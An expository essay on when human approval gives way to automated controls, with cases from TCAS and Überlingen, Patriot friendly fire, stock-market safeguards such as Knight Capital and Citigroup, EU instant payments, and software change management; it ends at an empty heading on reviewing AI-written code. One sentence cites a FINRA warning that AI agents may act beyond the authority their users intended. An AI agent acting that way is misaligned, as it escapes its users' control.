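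The instructor had reasons to follow the controller, because official guidance was contradictory. Since 1997, ICAO had told pilots in its training guidance to follow TCAS in such a conflict, but its operating procedures left captains free to use their own judgement. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's flight manual ranked controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and called the order to climb a recommendation, yet it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order. The crew had taken a TCAS course but had never practised using the system in a simulator. The BFU could not establish why the instructor decided as he did, but it believed the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not begun speaking first, seven seconds before the order to climb.

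### Putting the computer above the controller

The same conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan on 31 January 2001. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reports that the pilot of a Boeing 747 was descending with clearance and ignored a TCAS order to climb, while the crew of a DC-10 followed a TCAS order to descend. The pilots could see each other's aircraft and avoided a collision with violent manoeuvres, passing about ten metres apart. Visual contact did not help the crews at Überlingen in this way, because neither could judge the other's altitude against a dark sky.

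In August 2002, ICAO wrote to governments asking them to make sure that pilots followed TCAS orders. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) presents the later rule change mainly as a response to the Japanese investigation, and notes that in both cases a crew had manoeuvred against a TCAS order. ICAO's new procedure, in force from 2003, says pilots must follow the order "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may refuse only if obeying would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take precedence over TCAS.

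This is delegation in advance, and it leaves the controller with less power than an admiral, who can still veto actions under command by negation. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller can neither approve nor veto it, and may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the clearance.

A rule that always put the controller first would also have given both crews a single plan, but TCAS issues an order only when the controller has already failed to keep the aircraft apart, and it orders both crews at the same moment. FlightGlobal's reason for trusting TCAS first is that the controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately. On the night of the collision, Zurich's screen was refreshing only every 12 seconds. A crew that stops to ask for clearance loses time while the other crew is already following its own order, and the answer may come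 from someone who does not know what either computer has ordered. This makes collision avoidance the strongest case for removing a human clearance for the sake of coordination, because asking for clearance can itself put the two crews on incompatible plans.

EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes a later incident in which the rule worked. A controller told the crew of a Boeing 737 to climb immediately, and just afterwards TCAS ordered them to descend. They descended, the crew of the other aircraft climbed as ordered, and the two aircraft passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart. One incident is weak evidence of how often the rule prevents a collision, and these aircraft might have missed each other anyway.

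The rule removes the controller's authority only for about the last half minute. ICAO does not allow countries to count TCAS when they decide whether an area needs air traffic control, and airlines may fly for up to ten days with TCAS broken. The BFU blamed Zurich's staffing as well as the contradictory rules, and recommended at least two controllers on active duty at all times. It also asked ICAO to develop equipment that would automatically send TCAS orders to the ground. If a controller had noticed the conflict a minute earlier, neither crew would have heard an order from TCAS.

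### Patriot's two modes

Patriot entered service in January 1984 with two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode (management by consent), the computer tracks and classifies objects, but an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode (management by exception), the system fires unless an operator stops it, which is a form of veto control like the Navy's. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

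John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argues that a high risk of error was acceptable in a nuclear attack. Patriot operates in lower and more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley's early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use it.

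That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at coalition forces and cities. A short-range ballistic missile is in the air for only a few minutes, and detecting and classifying it takes up part of that time. According to Hawley, the engagement is too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each step. Crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no aircraft was lost, and the Army came to rely on the mode. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley says he warned against this in a 1992 paper, without effect.

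The pressure on Patriot operators came mainly from lack of time. Troops and towns depended on each shot, but an operator's pause would not cause a joint manoeuvre with another crew to fail. The argument for automatic fire therefore rested on how little time there was and on whether the computer could identify its targets.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army had up to 40 Patriot fire units, and four allies had another 22. The units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The first allied aircraft they shot down was a British Tornado, which the Patriot system had misclassified as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

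Commanders then tightened human control by having the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

Electromagnetic interference then made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. As it neared the expected target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

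The new safeguard had worked as a hard block until the director lifted it. He was approving an order to ready the launchers, but in automatic mode the same order also released the shot. Hawley writes that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. An approval is a weak safeguard if the approver does not know what it will trigger. Commanders had added the human decision one step too early, before the engagement they wanted to review.

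An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this judgment relies on hindsight, and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an F/A-18.

After the second loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific engagement. Hawley judges that this full approval requirement took Patriot out of combat, because there is often too little time to ask before a ballistic missile lands. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how many would have got through. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

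### How often Patriot was wrong

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, states that 18% of engagements by US Patriot units, or two out of eleven, were friendly fire. With so few engagements, one fewer mistake would have lowered the figure to 10%. The risk to an individual pilot on each flight was much lower than 18%, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting and Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000.

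Both figures are correct, and together they show why the automatic mode suited this war badly. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny rate of misclassification would make a large share of engagements wrong. To bring that share down to 1%, Patriot could have wrongly engaged no more than about one in 450,000 friendly flights.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, called the missile defence a substantial success but identified three failings behind the friendly fire. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in exercises. Air-defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". The operating method, which was largely automatic and taught crews to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack much better than a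 sky full of friendly aircraft. The board also counted a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its crew took for an enemy one. It recommended more operator control in future wars, supported by new software, displays and training.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Twenty years before the war, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the position Patriot's crews would be in. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate, which tends to be the hardest part of the job. The operator must also watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and take over with skills that have faded from lack of practice. Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more information faster than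 a person, a person cannot check each decision in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least experience of things going wrong.

Patriot's crews did not get that investment. After the war, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley found that the Army had trained crews in fixed drills and encouraged them to react quickly and trust the system without question. Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but the training did not cover this. Crews had the formal power to stop an engagement, but they had little real authority because they lacked the knowledge to tell a good engagement from a bad one. Hawley concludes that an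 automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He adds that the military's requirement for "positive human control", a forerunner of later US policy on autonomous weapons, had often meant little more than having someone sit at the console.

In 2006 the Army tested new software and a larger command team that would take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control van. Mistaken engagements like those in Iraq were still frequent in the test, but the crews had again been poorly trained, so the results are weak evidence of whether the new arrangement could work. By 2017 Hawley doubted that anyone could reliably supervise such a system, which casts doubt on the Defense Science Board's remedy as well. He still supported automatic fire against a mass missile attack, where operators who intervened too much could be overwhelmed.

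### What separates the cases

TCAS has a narrower task than Patriot. It has to keep apart aircraft that report their own altitudes, and it has only two directions to choose from. Patriot has to identify objects, sometimes when a friendly aircraft's identification signal has failed. The task also affected how well Patriot itself performed, since the same batteries succeeded against real ballistic missiles, which are an easier class of target to define. That advantage disappeared when the system reported a missile that was not there, because a clear task offers little protection if the computer is wrong about which task it faces.

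The fit between design and operating conditions explains much of Patriot's record, but it does not explain the Überlingen collision. Both aircraft had working transponders and working TCAS, and the encounter was the kind TCAS was designed for. The designers had also assumed that both crews would obey TCAS, but neither the rules nor the training ensured this. ICAO could correct the problem by changing what pilots did, whereas the Army would have had to change Patriot's software, the training and the flow of information between units.

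Independent information justifies a human decision only if it is good enough and arrives in time. The Zurich controller had a separate view of the traffic, but it was several seconds old and did not include the TCAS orders. The BFU concluded that a crew has no better basis for a decision than TCAS. Patriot's operators, however, needed reliable knowledge of which aircraft were friendly, which the computer could not provide. Other parts of the coalition had some of that knowledge, but the links to the batteries were too weak to deliver it. Giving the operators more authority would have helped only if they had also received that information.

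The consequences of a false alarm also differ greatly. A crew that obeys an unnecessary TCAS order climbs or descends a few hundred feet, reports it and returns to its assigned altitude. After an unnecessary Patriot launch, the operator may have only seconds to abort the missile, and must first realise that something is wrong.

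## Trading and payments since 1987

On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by more than a fifth, and many investors trying to sell could not reach a buyer. Dealers on NASDAQ, a stock market that still relied heavily on the telephone, left calls unanswered. The next year NASDAQ's operator made dealers fill small orders automatically at the prices they had posted. Dealers still set their prices but no longer approved each small trade. The main exchanges also introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading after a large fall.

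### From the trading floor to linked computers

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) kept people in its trades for much longer. Its floor staff handled most trading in its stocks by hand until October 2006, according to the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Rivals could complete a trade by computer almost at once, but they generally could not trade at a worse price than one displayed in New York, even if someone on the floor still had to confirm that price. A computerized trade could therefore be delayed until a person at another exchange responded. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which withdrew this protection from quotes that people handled manually. The NYSE then automated access to its quotes.

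Between January 2005 and October 2009, the average time the NYSE took to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7, and its share of trading in the stocks it lists fell from 79.1% to 25.1%. Daily trades in those stocks across all venues rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million, or nearly 950 a second. The SEC uses these figures to show how much trading changed, and leaves open whether long-term investors were better off. Mahoney and Rauterberg's *The Regulation of Trading Markets* describes electronic order books as having almost entirely replaced trading by telephone and on the floor.

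A firm that asked a person to approve each order could not compete in such a market. A market maker, for example, stands ready both to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between its two prices. It might offer to buy a share at $20.00 and sell it at $20.01 on five exchanges, for a profit of about half a cent a share. If news then raises the share's value to $20.05 and a person needs five seconds to approve a new price, faster traders have that long to buy at $20.01. The firm loses four cents on each share it sells them, about as much as it earns on eight ordinary ones.

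The firm could protect itself by quoting a much wider gap between its buying and selling prices, but brokers would then send their orders elsewhere. The pressure on the firm is mostly time pressure, but the links between exchanges add coordination pressure. A sale on one exchange changes what the firm can safely offer on the other four, and each of those quotes then has to wait for the same person to approve it.

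### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together, and their joint report is dated 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The joint report traces the fall to an investment company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company left the sale to a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The program finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, partly by hand, had taken the company more than five hours.

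Volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders bought contracts from the program and resold them within moments, often to each other. This raised volume without adding many buyers who would hold the contracts, and the program responded by selling faster. SIFMA's *Flash Crash Anniversary* (2020), a review by a securities industry association, reports that the E-mini fell 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

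At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, automatically paused trading for five seconds. According to FIA's *Special Report CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee*, the exchange designed the pause to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything, but it gave other traders' computers time to offer to buy. The joint report credits the pause with easing the pressure to sell, though a single episode cannot prove that, and FIA notes that the market stayed much thinner afterwards.

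Individual shares kept falling. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the market before restarting. This was prudent for each firm, but unlike the Chicago pause, which had stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, the firms' separate pauses mostly removed buyers. Other people kept sending sell orders when there was hardly anyone left to buy. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share.

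American prosecutors later accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the 2010 flash crash with large fake orders, though economists dispute how much these mattered. The crash also led military analysts to worry about a similar spiral between autonomous weapons.

### Limits set before the order

The SEC had proposed new controls in January 2010, before the crash, and adopted them that November as Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It mainly targeted "naked" access, in which a broker let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any check. People had already stopped reviewing these orders individually, and no automatic check had replaced that review.

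The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Approving each order by hand would not solve the problem, because a reviewer who needed only one second per order would take almost 17 minutes to review one second's output.

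Under the rule, a broker's computers must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed the customer's credit limit or the broker's capital limit. They must also catch orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition, such as an order for 2 shares at $2,000 from somebody who meant 2,000 shares at $2. Some brokers wanted to count only completed trades towards the limits. The SEC refused because a fast program can run up a large exposure before its orders are filled. However, it allowed brokers to count orders at less than full value if they were unlikely to result in trades.

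Staff look into a customer's finances and decide in advance how much the customer may risk. They delegate enforcement to a computer, which applies that limit to every order. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. With narrow exceptions, customers cannot run the controls themselves.

Limits that can be checked without waiting are also somewhat less flexible. Suppose a customer may risk $1 million in total across five exchanges, and the broker sets a separate limit of $200,000 at each. A customer who reaches the limit on one exchange has to stop there, even with $800,000 unused elsewhere, because the broker must assume that the other limits are fully used. A single shared limit would avoid this, but every order would then depend on an up-to-date total from all five exchanges.

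### Halts that spread

From 2013 the exchanges also confined trades in individual shares to price bands. For most of the day, the band for most large companies extends 5% above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The exchanges and the SEC agreed on the percentages and times beforehand, so no official has to decide during a crash whether a fall is justified.

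Halting one security can disrupt trading in another. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a basket of shares, and its price stays close to the basket's value because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They can do this only while they know what the shares are worth. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, citing an SEC study, reports that on 24 August 2015 E-minis fell by their 5% limit before the stock market opened, and trading in them stopped from 9:25 to 9:30. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, safeguards then kept nearly half of the shares held by ETFs from trading at the NYSE's opening, while ETF prices plunged. Nineteen percent of all ETFs fell by 20% or more.

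The disruption also reached options. SEC analysis found that the gap between buying and selling prices for options on the largest S&P 500 fund was 12 times as wide that morning as on the following days. The safeguards hid prices that other traders needed, though they did not cause the whole fall, since investors were already selling heavily. Halting the entire market avoids this mismatch because linked securities stop trading together. Such halts occurred four times in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

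### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's order router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, about a year after the market access rule began to apply to the firm. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares at the time. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's technicians began installing new code on the router's eight servers on 27 July, and one technician missed a server. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

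The router divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept trading long after it had filled them. In 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

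Staff had a chance to catch the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, a Knight system sent them 97 e-mails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on these messages, which Knight had not designed as alerts and employees did not usually read.

After the market opened, senior staff could see a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. At the error's average pace, the account would have passed that limit in about a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a failing system. Staff could have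 stopped the trading, but they did not know what was wrong or what to turn off.

A person could not have approved orders that produced nearly 1,500 trades a second. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking an automatic limit at the last point before the market and a human check much earlier. A second technician reviewing the installation could have noticed the forgotten server. That review would have briefly delayed one software change without delaying any customer's order.

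Knight had also completed the human part of the market access rule on paper. Its chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012 without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it covered only "processes" to comply with the rule. The reviews behind the certificate had not addressed what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The certificate was only a nominal approval of the limits, which are all a person still examines once computers handle the orders.

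### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London trading business had many more automatic checks than Knight, but a person could override most of them. Two British regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million for an error on 2 May 2022. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the error.

A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. At nearly $7,700 a unit, this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. Other fields showed the basket's correct total, but the trader checked only one. Because a data feed was down, that field multiplied the number of units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

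The order system then listed 711 warnings in a single box, with 18 lines visible at a time. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and overrode them without scrolling down. One of them covered the total value of the basket, but its warning gave no figure because the data was missing. A final box showed 291 remaining orders worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

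| Check | What it stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on individual orders | $248bn | $196bn |
| Soft blocks, which the trader overrode | Nothing | $196bn |
| Final confirmation by the trader | Nothing | $196bn |
| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | $7bn | $189bn |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163bn | About $26bn |
| The trader's cancellation, 14 minutes after the orders went in | The rest | $1.4bn already sold |

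The FCA says two hard blocks stopped 58 orders, while the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard-block alerts among the 711 alerts. One block limited each order to $2 billion and the other to 200 million shares. An order that broke both limits would have produced two alerts, so seven such orders would account for the difference, although neither regulator sets out this calculation. The seven orders that the trading algorithm refused cannot explain it, because a different system rejected them later, for missing data and closed markets.

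The hard blocks automatically removed more than half of the basket, whereas the trader confirmed a sale more than 3,000 times as large as intended. The trader was checking their own mistake and had just seen a figure that seemed to rule it out, so the case does not show that human confirmation is useless. Somebody else shown $196 billion might well have stopped. Soft warnings had also become routine. After an earlier error in November 2020, a trader on the same desk reported that one such pop-up appeared frequently. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, internal auditors found the same year that nobody monitored whether overrides were appropriate.

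In London, the hard blocks applied only to single orders. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket. The bank introduced it there 11 days after the error.

Like the confirmation box, the people monitoring the trading failed to stop the error. The team responsible was on leave, and its replacement did not pass on 284 alerts about very large orders. Another team, whose system had filtered out most of the alerts, sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had found the mistake while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The risk screen should have shown a holding of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative holding of $800 million that was growing fast. By then a major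 index of European shares had dropped just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and would probably have lost far more if the algorithm had not been spreading the sale over the day.

When limits replace individual approvals, the pressure to weaken approval shifts to the limits. In March 2020, as the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup staff raised the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15%, and did not review the new threshold until after the 2022 error. On another system, traders changed a size limit about 985 times in 14 months without knowing that the bank's policy required approval. Only 31 of these changes are recorded as increases, so most were probably not attempts to take larger risks, but traders were still setting the limit without anyone else's judgement.

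Removing a check that seems redundant can also go wrong. In 2021 Citigroup staff switched off a control because another system already did the same check, and a software fault disabled three more, including the one against duplicate orders. The bank then generated over a million orders for a single share, at about 600 a second, until the exchange noticed.

The market access rule covers an order whether a person, a conventional program or an AI agent produced it. FINRA, which supervises American brokers under the SEC, addressed AI agents in its December 2025 annual oversight report. Its listed risks included that agents may act without human validation and approval, or beyond the authority their user intended. FINRA suggested that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop, but did not require a person to approve every action.

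### Payments within ten seconds

Banks faced a similar problem with payments, which the European Union addressed in law. The Instant Payments Regulation (Regulation 2024/886) requires an instant payment in euros to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. European banks had commonly checked the names on each payment against lists of sanctioned people and organisations. When a name looked similar to one on a list, an employee had to investigate, which could take hours. Employees could not do this within ten seconds, so banks rejected many instant payments that later proved harmless. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for the regulation treated these rejections as one of the main obstacles to instant payments.

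The ten-second limit therefore came with a change in when banks check for sanctions. Banks must now screen their own customers at least once every calendar day, and immediately when new sanctions take effect, against the EU's lists of people whose assets are frozen. They may not screen the payer or the recipient against those lists again during an instant payment. An employee can still investigate a doubtful match, but the investigation concerns a customer's account, and no payment has to wait for the result.

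Each bank now depends on the other to have screened its customers properly. If the recipient's bank misses a sanctioned customer, the payer's bank is no longer allowed to run its own check, which might have caught the mistake. The arrangement suits sanctions because they apply to a person, who is either on a list or not when the payment starts. It would work less well for fraud, where the account holder may be genuine and only the payment suspicious. The regulation leaves banks' other duties against financial crime in place.

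Protection against mistakes and fraud depends partly on the payer. Before the payer authorises a payment, the bank must check the recipient's name against the account number and warn of a mismatch, but the payer can still proceed. Customers can also set a maximum for their instant payments, which the bank must enforce. Because customers can raise this limit before making a payment, it offers little protection once a fraudster has persuaded them to pay.

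## Approving software changes, 2009 to 2026

Knight Capital let a technician install trading code without a colleague checking the servers. Many other companies instead sent every change to their running systems to a change advisory board, a committee of managers and specialists that decides which changes may go ahead and when. This process records who approved what and satisfies segregation of duties, a common regulatory requirement that someone other than the author approve each change.

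### How the board became a bottleneck

A board that meets once a week can keep up only when there are few changes. According to O'Reilly's *Optimizing change management (phase 3)*, large organisations often make dozens or hundreds of changes a day. At 100 changes each working day, a two-hour weekly meeting would leave about 14 seconds for each.

The wait gets worse when teams depend on one another's releases. Suppose a new feature needs changes from four teams, and each team can finish its part only after the previous team's part is running. The feature then needs four weekly meetings, even if each change takes an afternoon to write. If the board sends the first change back, the other three teams lose a week as well.

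Teams respond by saving up changes and releasing them together, which makes failures harder to trace. If each change has a 2% chance of causing a failure, fifty separate releases will cause one failure on average, and staff will know at once which change to suspect. A single release containing all fifty has a 64% chance of failing, and any of the fifty could be responsible.

In 2009 John Allspaw and Paul Hammond told a conference that Flickr, the photo-sharing site where they worked, released software changes more than ten times a day. Older businesses later sped up their releases too. The fast-food chain Wendy's identified its change advisory board as the main constraint on its software delivery, according to IT Revolution's *DevOps and CAB* (2023), a conference talk by people involved in the project. The speakers credit a simpler approval process with faster and better releases.

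Boards also rarely rejected changes. sysdesign-wiki, an online reference on system design, quotes a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of about a million changes. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes in 2019. A board that never rejects a change looks like a case of nominal approval, but it may still reduce risk, because engineers may prepare more carefully, or drop a weak proposal, when they know a board will see it. The wiki therefore goes too far in concluding that such a board cannot be filtering out risk.

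### What replaced it

In the newer arrangement, an engineer proposes a small change and a colleague who knows the code reads and approves it. Automatic tests run on every proposal. If they pass, the change goes first to a few machines, often called canaries, while monitoring software checks for errors and slow responses. The release spreads to larger groups of machines if the figures stay normal, and the system restores the previous version if they don't.

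This keeps a human approval requirement but gives the decision to somebody nearby, who can often answer the same day. Software then decides whether to continue the release, under authority that people delegated to it in advance. This delegation works best for faults that appear quickly and that reverting the change can repair. Restoring last week's program does not bring back deleted customer records, and a canary release will not catch a billing error that shows up only at the end of the month.

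DORA, a research programme on software delivery now part of Google Cloud, recommends this arrangement, with extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. It would keep the board to tell teams about each other's plans and to make business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner. DORA considers boards good at spreading news of a change, but thinks their members are often too far from the code to understand what the change will do.

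### The survey evidence

DORA's case against boards rests on surveys of people who work in software. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim published the early results in their 2018 book *Accelerate*, which drew on more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. They recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked people to forward the invitation, so the sample was not random.

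Respondents reported how often their teams released changes, how long a finished change took to reach users, how long the team took to recover from a failure, and what share of releases caused a failure (the change fail rate). By sysdesign-wiki's thresholds, the best teams release several times a day, deliver a change in less than a day, recover within an hour, and have failures in no more than 15% of releases.

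Kosli, a company that sells software for recording changes, quotes the book's main finding on approval. Teams that needed approval from an outside body delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover, but their change fail rate was neither better nor worse. DORA's 2019 survey again linked outside approval to slower delivery and found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failures. In the book, teams that relied on review by colleagues and teams with no approval process both did well, so the results don't prove that review by colleagues prevents failures.

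Waiting for a meeting takes time, so the finding about speed is easy to believe, but the finding about failures is much harder to interpret. Suppose a bank's old, complicated system would fail after 20% of releases without an approval board, and the board reduces that to 15%. A younger company with simpler software has no board and also fails 15% of the time. A survey would show no difference between them, although the bank's board prevents a quarter of its failures. Failures can also lead to boards. DORA itself warns that organisations often respond to outages by adding approvals, which would make boards most common where systems were already unreliable.

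DORA also argues that heavy approval leads to larger and rarer releases, which fail more often, and says its data support this. If that is right, boards with an average failure rate must be catching some bad changes, because their delays alone would make the rate worse than average. The survey cannot distinguish these boards from useless ones. The failure rate also counts a five-minute fault the same as one that bankrupts the company, so a board that prevented one disaster in ten years would hardly affect it.

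Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a separate survey with a similar pattern. Effective change management was strongly correlated with systems staying available, but sending every change to a board was not. People whose systems rarely fail are likely to call their change management effective. A company could test what its own board achieves by letting a random half of its low-risk changes skip the board and comparing the failures in each half.

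### Drift towards the edge of safety

A company can also lose a check without deciding to remove it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen describes how this happens in industry. He pictures everyday practice as a point that moves inside three boundaries. The company fails financially if practice crosses the first, staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and there is an accident if it crosses the third. Managers push for efficiency and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move practice towards the accident boundary.

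People notice costs and workload every day, but they often learn where the limit of safe practice is only when they have an accident. Small adjustments that save effort and do no visible harm become normal. Safety campaigns counteract this, but the pressure to save money and effort never stops. Written rules do not prevent these changes either, because in Rasmussen's view nobody follows them to the letter, and civil servants can strike by doing exactly that.

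Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Equipment added to the ship, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had all affected its stability. Managers had moved it to a port with a different berth, and the crew worked under time pressure. People in different departments had made these decisions, each trying to save money or time, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used.

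A software team could drift in the same way. It might require two reviewers at first, then allow one for small changes, and over the following year engineers might call larger and larger changes small. The reviewer reads less closely because the tests are good, and the engineer who maintains the tests leaves gaps, expecting the reviewer to catch what they miss. Because nothing breaks, each step seems like a reasonable way to save time.

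*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation of this account. The result shows that Rasmussen's assumptions lead to drift, but real outages are a better test of whether the assumptions hold.

### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

On 19 July 2024 an update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the company's program go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends the program descriptions of new attack techniques to look for, which the company classes as configuration data, not code.

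One type of description had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Tests missed the mismatch because they put a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the last field, as did several successful releases. The July update was the first to need a real value there. An automatic validator, built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values, passed the update. The program then tried to read the missing 21st value and crashed the operating system.

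A person approving CrowdStrike's update could have caught the fault only by knowing about a mismatch in a different part of the software. A staged release would have revealed the crash without anyone needing to understand its cause, and CrowdStrike concluded that it should have used one. If the update had gone first to 1% of the devices that later crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

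The case supports only part of Rasmussen's account. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the company had relied on the validator and on its earlier successes, so each release that went well made the next look safer. But its analysis does not describe the company once staging releases of this content and gradually abandoning the practice because of cost or workload. There was time pressure, because the updates were meant to counter new attacks quickly, but CrowdStrike had accepted from the start the risk of releasing them everywhere at once.

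A December 2025 outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, fits the account better. The company's engineers were responding to a serious security flaw in widely used web software. Cloudflare (2025) reports that they began the main change through its gradual release system. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they switched the tool off through another system, which sends changes to every server within seconds. This triggered an old fault, and customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic had errors for 25 minutes. Automatic alerts came after three minutes, but the reversal began only after 24.

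The engineers had followed the standard procedure. Cloudflare had promised to make such changes safer after a similar outage 17 days earlier, but had not finished the work. Cloudflare later explained that releasing configuration changes gradually had taken each team significant effort, and that teams had not done it consistently. In this case, the easier way of working led towards an accident. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* calls safety work of this kind invisible, because nothing happens when it succeeds. Cloudflare's remedy was to make gradual release and automatic reversal the default, so that working safely would also be easy. Cloudflare says the completed work would have prevented both outages.

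### Reviewing what AI writes

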